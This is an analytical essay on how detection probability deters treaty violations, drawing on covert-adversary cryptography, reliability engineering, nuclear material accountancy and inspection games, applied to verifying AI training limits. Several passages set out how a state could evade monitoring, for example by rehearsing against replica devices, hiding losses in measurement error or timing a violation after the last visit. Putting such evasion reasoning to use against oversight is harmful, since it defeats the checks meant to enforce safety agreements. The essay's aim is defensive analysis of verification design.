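# Repeated inspections and the single decisive violation: how much detection probability deters a state

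## What a 50 percent chance of detection promises

States that agree to limit a dangerous technology usually want to check that the other side keeps its word. Arms control treaties have long relied on inspections, and researchers now propose similar checks for artificial intelligence. An AI treaty might cap the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. No inspection regime finds every violation, but a high enough probability of detection may deter a government from cheating at all. The probability needed depends a good deal on how often the government would have to cheat.

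Suppose that a check (an inspection, a sample or a test) reveals a violation half the time, independently of the other checks. A state that cheats in one round of inspection faces a 50 percent chance of detection. If it cheats in two rounds, the chance that inspectors catch it at least once rises to 75 percent. The chance is 96.9 percent over five rounds and 99.9 percent over ten.

The arithmetic runs through the chance of escape. Write ε for the probability that one check detects the violation in front of it. The violation escapes that check with probability 1 − ε and escapes k independent checks with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the chance of at least one detection is

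1 − (1 − ε)^k

The chance of detection compounds with repeated checks, so even a poor check can become likely to catch a violation. A check that detects a violation one time in ten has a more than 95 percent chance of detecting it at least once in 29 independent repetitions.

For a state that wants only one violation, however, k = 1. If it cheats in one of a hundred rounds and complies in the other 99, its risk of detection is still 50 percent. Even against a habitual cheater, the large numbers are less reassuring than they seem, because the first violation goes unnoticed half the time. A state that cheats in every round until inspectors catch it gets away with one violation on average, since the expected number of undetected violations before the first detection is (1 − ε)/ε. The formula is difficult to apply to AI because that one violation may matter.

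### The covert adversary

Both the symbol ε and the kind of cheater it suits come from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell presented the idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* at a conference in 2007 and published a longer journal version in 2010. The paper is about secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust one another want to compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs.

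Cryptographers had mostly modeled dishonest participants in two ways. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. A malicious party may do anything. Protocols that withstand malicious parties tend to be slow and computationally demanding, while those that assume semi-honest parties require a lot of trust. Aumann and Lindell placed the covert adversary in between: a party that wants to avoid exposure but will cheat if it expects to go unnoticed. They thought this described many "business, financial, political and diplomatic settings", where exposure would be too embarrassing for institutions to risk, as well as elections for the presidency of a country club. Such a party may still weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating, so the definition specifies a probability of detection.

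The 50 percent figure is the deterrence factor, ε, which is the guaranteed minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat in one run of the protocol. Aumann and Lindell define the guarantee relative to how often cheating succeeds. If a strategy leads to successful cheating with probability p, the honest parties catch the cheater with probability at least ε·p. They scale the guarantee by p because a party that behaves honestly 99 times in 100 can't be caught more than 1 percent of the time, so no protocol could promise to catch every adversary with probability one half. The guarantee covers each run separately and doesn't specify how many runs there will be or how many the adversary needs.

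Their basic protocol shows how a detection probability of one half can arise. One party has to send the other a scrambled version of a computation, and it could cheat by scrambling the wrong computation. So it sends two copies. The receiver picks one at random, asks the sender to unlock it and inspects it, and the parties then use the copy that stayed locked. If one of the two is false, the receiver inspects it half the time, and the parties use it the other half. If the sender provides ten copies and the receiver inspects nine, the detection probability ε rises to 9/10. Nine independent checks of a single copy, each with a 50 percent chance of detection, would have given 99.8 percent. The protocol's figure is lower because each inspection looks at a different copy and the cheater needs to falsify only one.

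The definition thus allows cheating to succeed, as Aumann and Lindell stress. The cheater may learn secrets or bias the result, and the honest parties have only a reasonable chance of finding out. Faust, Hazay and colleagues describe the same definition from the cheater's side in *Financially Backed Covert Security*, as a fixed probability 1 − ε of breaking the protocol's security.

Later cryptographers tried to make exposure more damaging. In *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012), Asharov and Orlandi gave the honest party a certificate it can publish to convince outsiders that the other party cheated. They believed fear of public humiliation or legal trouble would then make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. Faust and colleagues were less confident in reputation, at least on the internet, where a disgraced participant can return under a new name. In their scheme, every party puts down a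 deposit, and a judge destroys the cheater's deposit on proof of cheating. Both approaches increase the penalty for being caught without lowering the chance that a given attempt succeeds.

### Many checks on one act, or one check on each of many

The exponent k counts the checks that actually meet a violation. Rounds in which the state behaved add nothing to it. With checks that are independent and work half the time, seven of them can therefore mean quite different things:

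| Arrangement | Checks that meet a violation | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|
| One violation, seven checks on it | 7 | 99.2% |
| Seven rounds with one check each, cheating in all seven | 7 | 99.2% |
| Seven rounds with one check each, cheating in three | 3 | 87.5% |
| Seven rounds with one check each, cheating in one | 1 | 50% |

For a government that fears one particular violation, a 99.2 percent chance of detection is more reassuring when it comes from seven checks on that violation than from one check on each of seven violations. In the first case, the violation has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection. In the second, inspectors will almost certainly catch the state at some point, but each violation still has a 50 percent chance of going undetected. That is adequate if each violation brings a small gain and the state needs many of them, as with someone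 who cheats a little on every tax return, but it is a poor guarantee against a state that needs only one.

The same difference appears within a single computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to audit companies that train and run AI models for them, by dividing the work into blocks that the customer can verify separately. If the company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer samples ten, the chance of detection is about 65 percent. Checking 1 percent of the work is this effective only because the tampering affects a tenth of it. If the company could get what it wanted by altering one block, the same ten samples would have a 1 percent chance of detecting it.

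### Why one detection might be enough

Proposals for AI treaties have since adopted the concept of the covert adversary from cryptography. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a proposed system for monitoring data centers under an agreement between rival states. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic of AI servers and send the foreign verifier only hashes, short codes that identify the data. The verifier could later pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching data inside an isolated facility on its own premises. There, computers that each side trusts would repeat the calculation and compare results.

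Cankaya argues that such a system can tolerate some gaps in its defences, even against some of the most capable hackers in the world. A covert attacker loses the first time it is detected, whereas an openly malicious one can keep trying. The defender can therefore add detection methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk, which makes a covert adversary "(far) less costly to defend against". *Trusting What You Cannot See* bases its case on a similar idea, that a single detection destroys trust for good.

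This reasoning combines two arguments. The first is that adding detection methods puts more checks on the same act, which works against a state that cheats only once. The second is that random sampling has to catch only one instance of cheating, but this depends on there being many instances to catch. A large covert computation may well produce thousands, which is a reason for optimism about monitored chips. But the draft leaves open whether defeating a slowdown treaty would take several covert training runs, and at what scale. If one run would be enough, repeated rounds of inspection over the life of a treaty help much less than repeated checks on that run.

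The meaning of "covert" has also shifted a little. The original definition allows any ε above zero and lets the user decide how large it must be. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), a technical paper from the same month, describes a covert adversary as one that complies only when monitoring makes detection highly likely. Such a state might well cheat if the chance of detection were 50 percent.

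One detection is enough only if people believe it. Aumann and Lindell's definition therefore requires that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a real cheater could blame a fault in the protocol, and that all the honest parties name the same culprit, or nobody could punish it. A mismatch in a data center's records is weaker evidence because, as Cankaya acknowledges, it could come from an attempt at evasion, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or software that misjudges an unusual case. The system in the draft would also screen millions of workloads a day, so even if only one in a million set off a false alarm, there would be some every day.

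Readers raised this point in comments on the online version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. AI programs would do some of the checks by judging whether a use of a model is allowed, and such programs make mistakes. A patient cheater could keep its violations within the normal range of errors, so that the verifier gets used to dismissing them. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate an anomaly, with more disclosure at each step, but the draft does not work out that procedure.

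### What the claim needs

Even with a trustworthy alarm, the argument that a covert cheater is cheap to defend against needs three conditions.

The first is that the checks do not all fail together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer caught a given violation half the time (an invented figure, for illustration) and the layers were fully independent, at least one would catch it 98.4 percent of the time. A common failure, in which one cause disables several layers at once, would take away much of that protection. Cankaya writes that the security of cross-checks between devices depends on the devices not sharing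 vulnerabilities, and that a state can rehearse an attack in secret on a replica of the monitoring system and use it only once it works reliably. The state would still have to get through every layer at the same time, but its chances at each one would no longer be an independent 50 percent.

The state must also have no safe time or place to cheat. In Cankaya's design, the hashes and the underlying data stay in storage, so the verifier can sample any past day for as long as the records exist, and a state gains nothing by waiting for inspectors to leave. This protection covers only the hardware inside the system. One commenter objected that a government working with its own companies could build data centers the verifier doesn't know about. The reply called this a very important problem but outside the draft's scope.

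Finally, the penalty has to matter after the cheating has succeeded. Aumann and Lindell point out that the threat of arrest does less to discourage a bank robber who may keep the stolen money. Under the strongest version of their definition, a cheater learns the other parties' secrets only if its cheating goes undetected. A treaty has no obvious equivalent. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after it ends, the state already has the model and can copy and move the file. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* acknowledges in a footnote that deterrence requires timely consequences.

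One training run might be enough for a state, because a finished model can go on working long after the run ends, in as many copies as the available chips allow. Baker and colleagues warn that one-sided restraint could leave the compliant side at a strategic disadvantage. It is uncertain whether the other side's advantage would last, and *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks commentary on AI verification, suggests that neither side may be able to count on keeping a temporary lead.

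The large-scale computing that Baker and colleagues want to oversee involves thousands of AI chips over several months, so even a state that cheats only once may have to hide that violation from many checks.

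## Probability: when repeated checks add up and when they fail together

The compounding formula holds for repeated checks on the same violation only if each check has an independent chance of finding it. Annual audits of a company come fairly close. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), describes a hypothetical company that handles personal data under Indian law and has 20 controls, or safeguards, to maintain. An auditor inspects eight of them each year and recognizes a deficiency in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. Each year, a deficient control therefore has a 40 percent chance of being inspected and a 32 percent chance of being detected. Over three annual audits, the chance of detection rises to 1 − 0.68³, or 68.6 percent.

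Compounding is the right calculation here because the deficiency remains when the auditor returns. If the company had broken a rule once, in the first year, and left nothing for later auditors to find, its risk would have stayed at 32 percent however many audits followed.

Auditors also get many chances to find a fault when it appears in many places, like the tampering spread over a hundred blocks of a computation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether an organization still understands the research that AI systems do for it. If a quarter of all such tests would fail, 17 tests give a 99 percent chance of at least one failure, and one failure is enough to justify a closer look. For lower failure rates, the paper recommends that auditors also look for warning signs.

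An auditor who draws a faulty item must also recognize what is wrong with it, as *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) points out. Auditors can make each year's draw independent of the last by holding a proper lottery, but they have much less control over recognition. Suppose that the company's auditor misses 20 percent of deficiencies because the audit method cannot reveal deficiencies of that kind in any year. Compared with missing 20 percent independently each year, the chance of detection over three audits falls from 68.6 to 62.7 percent, which hardly matters. Over ten audits it falls from 97.9 to 79.5 percent, and no number of further audits will lift it above 80. A bad lottery would be worse. Even with independent misses, an auditor who inspected the same eight controls every year would have a 39.7 percent chance of finding a given deficiency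 after three years, and further audits would barely raise it.

### When nobody knows how good the checks are

The calculations so far took the detection rate as known. In practice, inspectors may have only a rough idea of how well their checks work against a method of cheating they have never seen. Write p for the detection rate against one particular violation, and suppose that p is the same for every check but uncertain. The escape probability after n checks is then an average over the possible values of p, and it obeys

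E[(1 − p)^n] ≥ (1 − E[p])^n

where E stands for the average. The right-hand side is the escape probability that inspectors would calculate if they put their best estimate of p into the compounding formula. It is always too low, unless p is certain or there is only one check.

Suppose a new sensor has a detection rate of either 90 percent or 10 percent, with equal probability. The average rate is 50 percent, so the compounding formula gives a 25 percent chance that a violation escapes two checks. But that chance is 1 percent if the sensor is good and 81 percent if it is bad, which averages to 41 percent. The extra 16 percentage points are exactly the variance of p, a measure of how uncertain the detection rate is. The formula also gives too low a figure for more checks, because (1 − p)^n curves upward, so its average over the possible values of p is greater than its value at the average p.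 Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.

Uncertainty about the checks raises the escape probability only when it concerns something they share, as when ten sensors are either all good or all bad. If each sensor came from a different manufacturer and was good or bad independently of the others, the escape probability would go back to 0.5 to the tenth power, about 0.1 percent.

Two further cases show how large the error can become. In both, a single check detects the violation half the time on average.

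In the first case, inspectors know nothing about p, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The escape probability after n checks is the integral of (1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). After ten checks it is 1/11, or about 9 percent, roughly ninety times the figure under independence. The first check detects half of all violations. The violations it misses tend to be harder to detect, so the second check finds only a third of the remainder, the third a quarter, and the eleventh a twelfth. Inspectors would need 999 checks to lower the escape probability to 0.1 percent, the figure for ten checks under independence.

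The second case is less forgiving. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the violator has a method that defeats every check. If it has no such method, each check detects the violation 62.5 percent of the time, independently. The average is again 50 percent, since 0.8 × 62.5 = 50. The escape probability is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^n

The second term shrinks quickly and the first doesn't shrink at all, so the chance of detection has a ceiling of 80 percent.

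| Number of checks | Escape if checks are independent | Escape if p could be anything from 0 to 1 | Escape with a 20% chance of a method that defeats every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 20.0% |

All three columns start at the same value, so an inspectorate that knows only how often a single check succeeds cannot tell which column applies to it.

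### Common causes and the beta factor

Reliability engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because backup equipment is of little use if it breaks down together with the equipment it is meant to replace. Two pumps may stop because of the same flood, or because the same technician serviced both of them wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Their simplest way of handling it is the beta-factor model, which divides the failures of a unit into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable all the units at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each unit separately. If one unit fails with a small probability q, then n units all fail with a probability of roughly

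βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

If each pump fails one time in 100, two independent pumps would both fail one time in 10,000, and three would fail together one time in a million. But if β, the share of each pump's failures that come from causes common to all the pumps, is 10 percent, two pumps fail together about 11 times in 10,000. A third pump barely helps, because the common causes alone disable all three about one time in 1,000.

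For an inspectorate, a "failure" is a check that misses a violation. The 20 percent case above is a beta-factor model with a β of 0.4, because a single check misses 50 percent of violations and the method that defeats every check accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points. The approximate formula is slightly off when misses are this frequent, but the expression given with that case is exact. The model is crude because a cause may disable only some of the checks, and engineers have more detailed versions for such cases. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a partial overlap of this kind in the filters around AI chatbots. Text that the filter on incoming messages cannot parse will often get past the filter on outgoing messages too, so a company in India cannot multiply the miss rates it measured in English to estimate how often both filters will fail.

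The best protection against a common cause of failure is to use checks that don't share it. Suppose inspectors replace ten checks of one kind with five each of two unrelated kinds, and the violator has an independent 20 percent chance, for each kind, of having a method that defeats every check of that kind. The chance of escape drops from 20 percent to about 4 percent. This is the main argument for the six different layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. At the earlier illustrative rate of 50 percent per layer, six independent layers would have a 98.4 percent chance of detecting a violation. A 20 percent chance that one method defeats all six would reduce that to just under 80 percent. Whether the layers are "largely independent" therefore matters more than whether there are five or six of them.

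### Rehearsal

Engineers can estimate β from records of past breakdowns, but nobody has such records for a determined government trying to evade a new kind of treaty. The deeper difficulty is that a violator will search for a common cause of failure and use it on purpose, whereas a flood hits the weak point of a pumping station only by chance. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate inspection problems from quality control because quality control involves no strategic adversary.

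Private rehearsal, which Cankaya raises as a danger for monitored data centers, makes that search much easier. A state that owns copies of the inspectors' equipment can try a method on them as often as it likes, and nobody counts its failures. If the method works on many copies, it will probably work on the installed devices too, because they have the same design. The installed devices' outcomes are then correlated even if they are in different buildings and never exchange a signal. If a state starts with no idea of the detection rate and its method passes ten trials, the earlier arithmetic gives a probability of 11 in 12 that the method will pass the next one.

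Rehearsal also lets the state learn whether its method can defeat every check before it decides whether to cheat. In the 20 percent case, the state cheats only if the method works and complies otherwise. The overall chance of an undetected violation is still 20 percent, but now every attempt succeeds. The inspectors never catch anyone, so their record looks the same as it would if the treaty had deterred all cheating.

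Something similar happens when the detection rate, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without rehearsal, a state that cheats has a 9 percent chance of escaping ten checks, odds few governments would accept. If the state can measure p in advance and cheats only when its chance of escape is better than even, it will cheat about 7 percent of the time and succeed in about 72 percent of those cases.

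These figures assume that the state can copy every means of detection it will face, and that the copies behave like the originals. That is plausible for a device the state can buy or build, but less plausible for foreign intelligence services, and the state can hardly rehearse against a whistleblower. Secret differences between devices, or frequent changes to them, would also make a rehearsal less informative.

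### One balance or twelve

In all of these cases an extra check was at worst useless, but in nuclear accounting, more frequent tests can reduce the chance of detecting a loss.

To check whether plutonium or uranium is missing from a plant, inspectors measure the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when nothing is missing, because no measurement is exact. So inspectors set a threshold and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds it. A lower threshold lets them detect smaller losses but causes more false alarms.

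*On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) examines how drawing up the balance more often, say every month instead of every year, affects the chance of detection. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) sets out the problem and the result. A violator wants to remove a fixed total amount of material over a sequence of periods and may divide it among them in any way, unknown to the inspectors. The inspectors may combine the results of the periods in any test that keeps the total probability of a false alarm over the whole sequence at an agreed level. They want the highest probability of detection that they can guarantee however the violator divides the material. The optimal test is a single balance for the entire time, which ignores all the stocktakings in between.

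Part of the explanation is that neighbouring balances share some errors. The stock at the end of January is also the stock at the start of February. If inspectors overstate it by one kilogram, the error hides a one-kilogram loss in January's balance and creates a false one in February's. The two errors cancel in the annual balance, which does not use the end-of-January figure. Other errors, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly heavy, affect every month in the same direction.

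Statisticians can recombine the monthly figures so that they are no longer correlated. Avenhaus and Spannagel (1997), in *Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors*, use such a method because it is technically convenient, and note that it doesn't necessarily detect more. Monthly testing remains weak even then, because twelve tests create twelve chances of a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold, while the violator can keep each monthly loss small.

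With normally distributed errors, a single test has the detection probability

Φ(M/σ − z)

which Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, derive for the whole sequence. M is the missing amount, σ is the standard deviation of the balance, and z is the threshold measured in standard deviations. Φ converts the result into a probability. Suppose that an annual balance with a 5 percent false-alarm probability would detect a certain loss 95 percent of the time. Now replace it with twelve monthly tests, keep the total false-alarm probability at 5 percent, and assume for simplicity that the monthly errors are independent and equally large. The threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations. If the violator removes the same total in twelve equal parts, the chance that at least one monthly test detects it is only about 43 percent.

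But if the violator took everything in one month, the missing amount would be more than eleven times the standard deviation of that month's balance, and the monthly test would almost certainly detect it within weeks. The 1981 result applies to the worst case, which may not be an impatient violator. Avenhaus and Spannagel also find that cumulative balances are better for detecting slow losses, and that separate balances are better for showing when a sudden loss occurred. Detecting a single decisive violation therefore depends heavily on whether the state can spread it thinly enough to look like measurement error.

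The result also assumes that a late detection is no worse than an early one. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg write that inspectors should wait as long as possible to get a high probability of detection, but test along the way to detect a violation early. When Avenhaus and Zamir changed their model so that delay harmed the inspector and the violator could abandon its plan halfway, the inspector had reason to raise an alarm before the end. If a treaty allows only a short time to respond, even the most powerful test is of little use when its result comes a year later.

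### False alarms accumulate too

The false alarms that made the monthly tests so weak follow the same arithmetic as detection. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) write the overall false-alarm probability as one minus the product of each stage's probability of no false alarm. If every check has a 1 percent chance of accusing an honest state, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation over 100 checks is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. If the checks go on forever, a false alarm becomes certain, so statisticians instead use the average number of checks until the first one, which is 100 at a 1 percent rate. When false alarms share a cause, they tend to come in bursts, so the chance of at least one grows more slowly.

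An inspectorate can keep the total false-alarm probability down by demanding stronger evidence before each alarm, but it will then miss more violations. Suppose a check has a 1 percent false-alarm probability and detects a given violation half the time, with the same bell-shaped errors as before. To hold the total over 100 such checks to 5 percent, inspectors must reduce the false-alarm probability of each check to about 0.05 percent, which lowers its chance of detecting the violation from 50 to 17 percent. Holding the total to 1 percent lowers that chance to 8 percent.

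If the chance of detection at each check falls from 50 percent to 8 percent, a state that cheats at all 100 checks gains almost nothing. Inspectors would still catch it at least once with a probability above 99.9 percent, if the checks are independent. But a state that cheats once, and meets one check, gets the full reduction in risk.

Inspectors also cannot get around the problem by running several statistical tests on the same data and acting on any signal. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg report that people had proposed this several times, but reject it because the false-alarm probability would get out of control. An inspectorate that tolerates no false alarms will detect nothing, because the only sure way to avoid them is never to raise an alarm. Avenhaus (2004) assumes zero detection in this case when modelling the trade-off between false alarms and detection in *Applications of Inspection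 Games*.

How strict the threshold must be depends on what happens after an alarm. Even one false alarm in 100 checks may be too many if an alarm means a public accusation, but that rate is probably tolerable if inspectors just go back and look again, and they can then keep the more sensitive check. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg mention a search for errors in the recorded data as one possible follow-up, though in 1985 there was no generally accepted procedure. The second look should use different equipment where possible, because a faulty scale will give the same wrong reading twice.

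## Inspection games: a violator who chooses when to act

The calculations so far took the rounds in which a state cheats as given, but a government that wants only one violation can choose when to commit it. If it can tell when inspectors are unlikely to come, it will cheat then, and the average chance of detection over the year is a poor measure of its actual risk. This makes inspection a game in the mathematical sense, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

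According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the earliest known inspection game over time is in Dresher's 1962 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. Dresher considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as items from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. According to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, studies of the test ban dominated the field until about 1968 and paid less attention to measurement errors.

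Dresher's game has n periods, and the inspectors may make m visits, with m smaller than n. The state plans at most one violation and sees each visit as it happens, so it always knows how many visits are left. A visit is certain to reveal the violation if both occur in the same period, and otherwise reveals nothing.

### One period at a time

The smallest version has two periods and one visit. Let an undetected violation be worth 1 to the state and compliance 0. A detected violation costs it b, so b is the size of the penalty relative to the gain. In the first period, the state's payoffs are:

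| | State complies now | State cheats now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit now | 1 | −b |
| Inspectors stay away | 0 | 1 |

The top left entry is 1, even though the state has done nothing wrong yet, because the inspectors have used their only visit and the state can cheat safely in the second period. If the inspectors stay away while the state complies, they will certainly come in the second period, and the state gets nothing.

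Both sides have to randomise, because each can exploit a predictable choice by the other. If the inspectors always visit in the first period, the state will wait, and if they always save the visit, it will cheat at once. Similarly, if the state always cheats in the same period, the inspectors will visit in that period.

The inspectors should visit in the first period with the probability p that makes cheating now and waiting equally good for the state. Cheating now brings the state (1 − p) − bp on average, and waiting brings it p, the chance that the inspectors have already used their visit. These are equal when p = 1/(2 + b). If the penalty equals the gain, so that b = 1, the inspectors should visit in the first period one time in three, and the state can still expect to gain 1/3. Visiting in the first period half the time would be worse for the inspectors, because the state could wait and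 find the second period uninspected half the time.

A longer game is a chain of such tables. If the state complies in the first of ten periods, the two sides go on to a game of nine periods, with one fewer visit left if the inspectors came. Working backwards from the last period gives the value of every shorter game, and these values determine the best choices in the first period.

### Ten periods and five visits

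Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved the whole chain at once, and for any number of violations. Write k for the number of violations the state intends, at most one per period, and r₁, r₂, …, r_k for what it gains from the first, second and later ones if they go undetected. The game ends when the inspectors catch a violation. The state then pays b times the gain it was attempting, but keeps what it gained before. C(n, m) stands for the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. The state's expected gain is

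G = [r₁·C(n − 1, m) + r₂·C(n − 2, m) + … + r_k·C(n − k, m)] / S(n, m)

where

S(n, m) = C(n, 0)·b^m + C(n, 1)·b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

and the inspectors should visit in the first period with probability

p = S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m)

They then apply the same formula in each later period, with the numbers of periods and visits that remain.

The first example has ten periods, five visits and no penalty for detection beyond the end of the game (b = 0). Only the last term of S is then nonzero, so S = C(10, 5) = 252. A single violation worth 1 has an expected gain of C(9, 5)/252 = 126/252, so it goes undetected half the time. The inspector visits in the first period with probability one half and is equally likely to choose any set of five periods.

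A state that commits five violations is much less likely to escape detection. It escapes only if the five visits fall in exactly the five periods in which it complied, which happens in one of the 252 possible schedules. Five independent checks at 50 percent each would miss all five violations one time in 32. The quota does better because inspectors never visit the same period twice, so each visit to a compliant period leaves fewer compliant periods for the remaining visits.

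If the penalty equals the gain (b = 1), S is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 + 252 = 638, and a state that plans one violation still expects to gain 126/638, or about 0.20.

| Violations planned | Chance that all escape, no penalty | Expected number undetected, no penalty | Expected gain, penalty equal to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 0.81 | 0.32 |
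| 5 | 0.4% | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Planning five violations instead of one adds only a third of a violation to the expected total, because the game usually ends early. But without a penalty, the first violation still goes undetected half the time in every row.

The penalty also lets the inspectors save visits for later, which lowers their chance of coming in the first period from 50 to 40 percent. A state that cheats at once now escapes 60 percent of the time, and its average gain falls from 0.50 to 0.20 only because it suffers the penalty when caught. The penalty therefore improves deterrence by making cheating less attractive on average, but it weakens assurance because a state that accepts the gamble is more likely to succeed.

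### The same schedule for one violation or many

The formula for p contains the number of periods, the number of visits and the penalty, but not k, the number of violations the state plans. The best schedule is therefore the same whether the state plans one violation or five.

This is easiest to see without a penalty. If every set of five periods is equally likely to be inspected, no period is safer than another, so the state cannot improve its odds by timing, whatever its plans. For nonzero penalties, von Stengel found no intuitive explanation better than the algebra. Dresher had solved the two extreme cases, a single violation and as many as possible, but did not work out the visiting probabilities. Von Stengel suspects that if Dresher had, he would have noticed that they were identical in both cases.

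The inspectors' best schedule is the same however many violations the state still intends, so they can follow it without knowing that number. This matters in practice because, after a period without a visit, they don't know whether the state cheated, and so don't know how many violations remain.

Inspectors therefore do not need to know whether they face a habitual or a one-time cheater, though their results will differ greatly between the two. Von Stengel gives the example of nuclear material stolen in several portions, where the largest reward comes when the thief has enough for a bomb. If only the fifth portion is worth anything, and being caught only ends the game, the state's chance of success is 1/252. If one theft were enough, the same schedule would give it a chance of 1/2. Closing that gap would take more visits, or a violation that the state has to spread over more periods, because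 better timing of the visits cannot do it.

Von Stengel proves that the schedule is independent of k only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. A state seeking one very large gain will probably face a smaller penalty, relative to that gain, than one that cheats often for small gains, and the two call for different schedules. Suppose inspectors make every set of five periods equally likely, which is right when there is no penalty, but the state fears a penalty equal to its gain. It will wait until the visits run out, which happens before the last period half the time, and its expected gain will be 0.50 instead of 0.20. If inspectors instead hold back visits because they expect the state to fear a penalty, and it does not, it will cheat at once and escape 60 percent of the time instead of 50. So inspectors don't need to know how often a state means to cheat,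 but they do need some idea of how large its gain would be relative to the penalty it fears.

### Announcing the odds

In the games so far, the inspectors gained whatever the state lost. Real inspectors would rather see compliance than catch a violation, because even a detected violation means that the treaty has failed. If inspectors with these preferences decide afresh in every period whether to visit, the state will still cheat some of the time. If it were sure to comply, the inspectors would prefer to save their visit, and the state would then gain by cheating.

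Maschler (1966) found a way out of this circle in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. The method relies on the inspector being able to announce in advance the probability that it will visit, while the other side, which has already promised to comply, can hardly announce a probability of breaking its word.

Suppose the inspectors announce the same p as before and commit to it, for example by letting what von Stengel calls a "roulette wheel" decide each visit in a way the state can verify. The state knows p but not the outcome of each draw. At this p it gains as much by complying as by cheating, and if p were slightly higher, it would gain strictly more by complying. The state therefore complies as long as visits remain.

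The state's expected gain doesn't change, but the inspectors benefit because they no longer suffer violations while they still have visits left. Suppose a detected violation harms them half as much as an undetected one, and the state's penalty again equals its gain. In the game with two periods and one visit, their expected loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3 of the harm from an undetected violation. With ten periods and five visits, it falls from 0.73 to 0.20.

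The difficulty is keeping to the announcement. Under this arrangement the inspectors make repeated visits and find nothing, and whenever the draw calls for a visit, they would be better off saving it for later. If the state suspects that they will, the announcement no longer deters it. An inspectorate that is short of money and confident of a state's good behaviour might well be tempted to skip visits, so the state should be able to check the draw.

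### After the last visit

Maschler's result holds only while inspections remain. Once the inspectors have used the last one, a state that has counted them knows it runs no risk, and it commits its violations in the periods left.

Under the announced schedule, the state's whole expected gain comes from the chance that the inspectors make their fifth and last visit before the tenth period. The probability of this is exactly 126/638. A patient state therefore gets a free opportunity to cheat, after a flawless record, about one time in five, and otherwise it never cheats. A few free periods at the end are worth little to a habitual cheater, but one is enough for a state that needs only a single decisive violation.

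A heavier penalty makes a free period less likely, because lower odds of detection are then enough to deter the state early on and the inspectors can save more visits for the end. The chance of a free period falls to 7 percent if the penalty is twice the gain, and to 0.05 percent if it is ten times the gain, though a penalty that large may not exist when the gain is very large. The chance never reaches zero, and Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that no inspection strategy in this game fully deters the state, whatever the payoffs.

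The state can exploit a fixed quota of visits if it can count them as they happen. Avenhaus and Krieger also solve a game in which both sides fix their plans in advance and the state learns nothing from the visits along the way. With ten periods, five visits and a penalty for detection equal to the gain from an undetected violation, each period has a 50 percent chance of a visit, and the state's expected gain is zero. With six visits, the state would expect to lose 20 percent of the gain from an undetected violation. If it could count the six visits as they happened, it would instead expect to gain about 10 percent of that amount.

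Without a penalty, however, counting inspections does not help the state, and a single violation goes undetected half the time in both games. Counting is useful because it lets the state wait for a period when it risks no penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger note that the state can observe on-site visits, whereas instruments and remote surveillance can operate without the state knowing when it is being watched.

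### Random visits and sealed records

Part of the remedy is to keep the chance of a visit above zero at all times. Von Stengel mentions that a treaty could fix a frequency of visits instead of a quota, and use a public randomising device. If a visit occurs in each period with independent probability p, the state learns nothing about future visits from past ones. One violation then has an expected gain of 1 − (1 + b)p in every period, including the last. This is zero or less once p reaches 1/(1 + b), which is one half when the penalty equals the gain.

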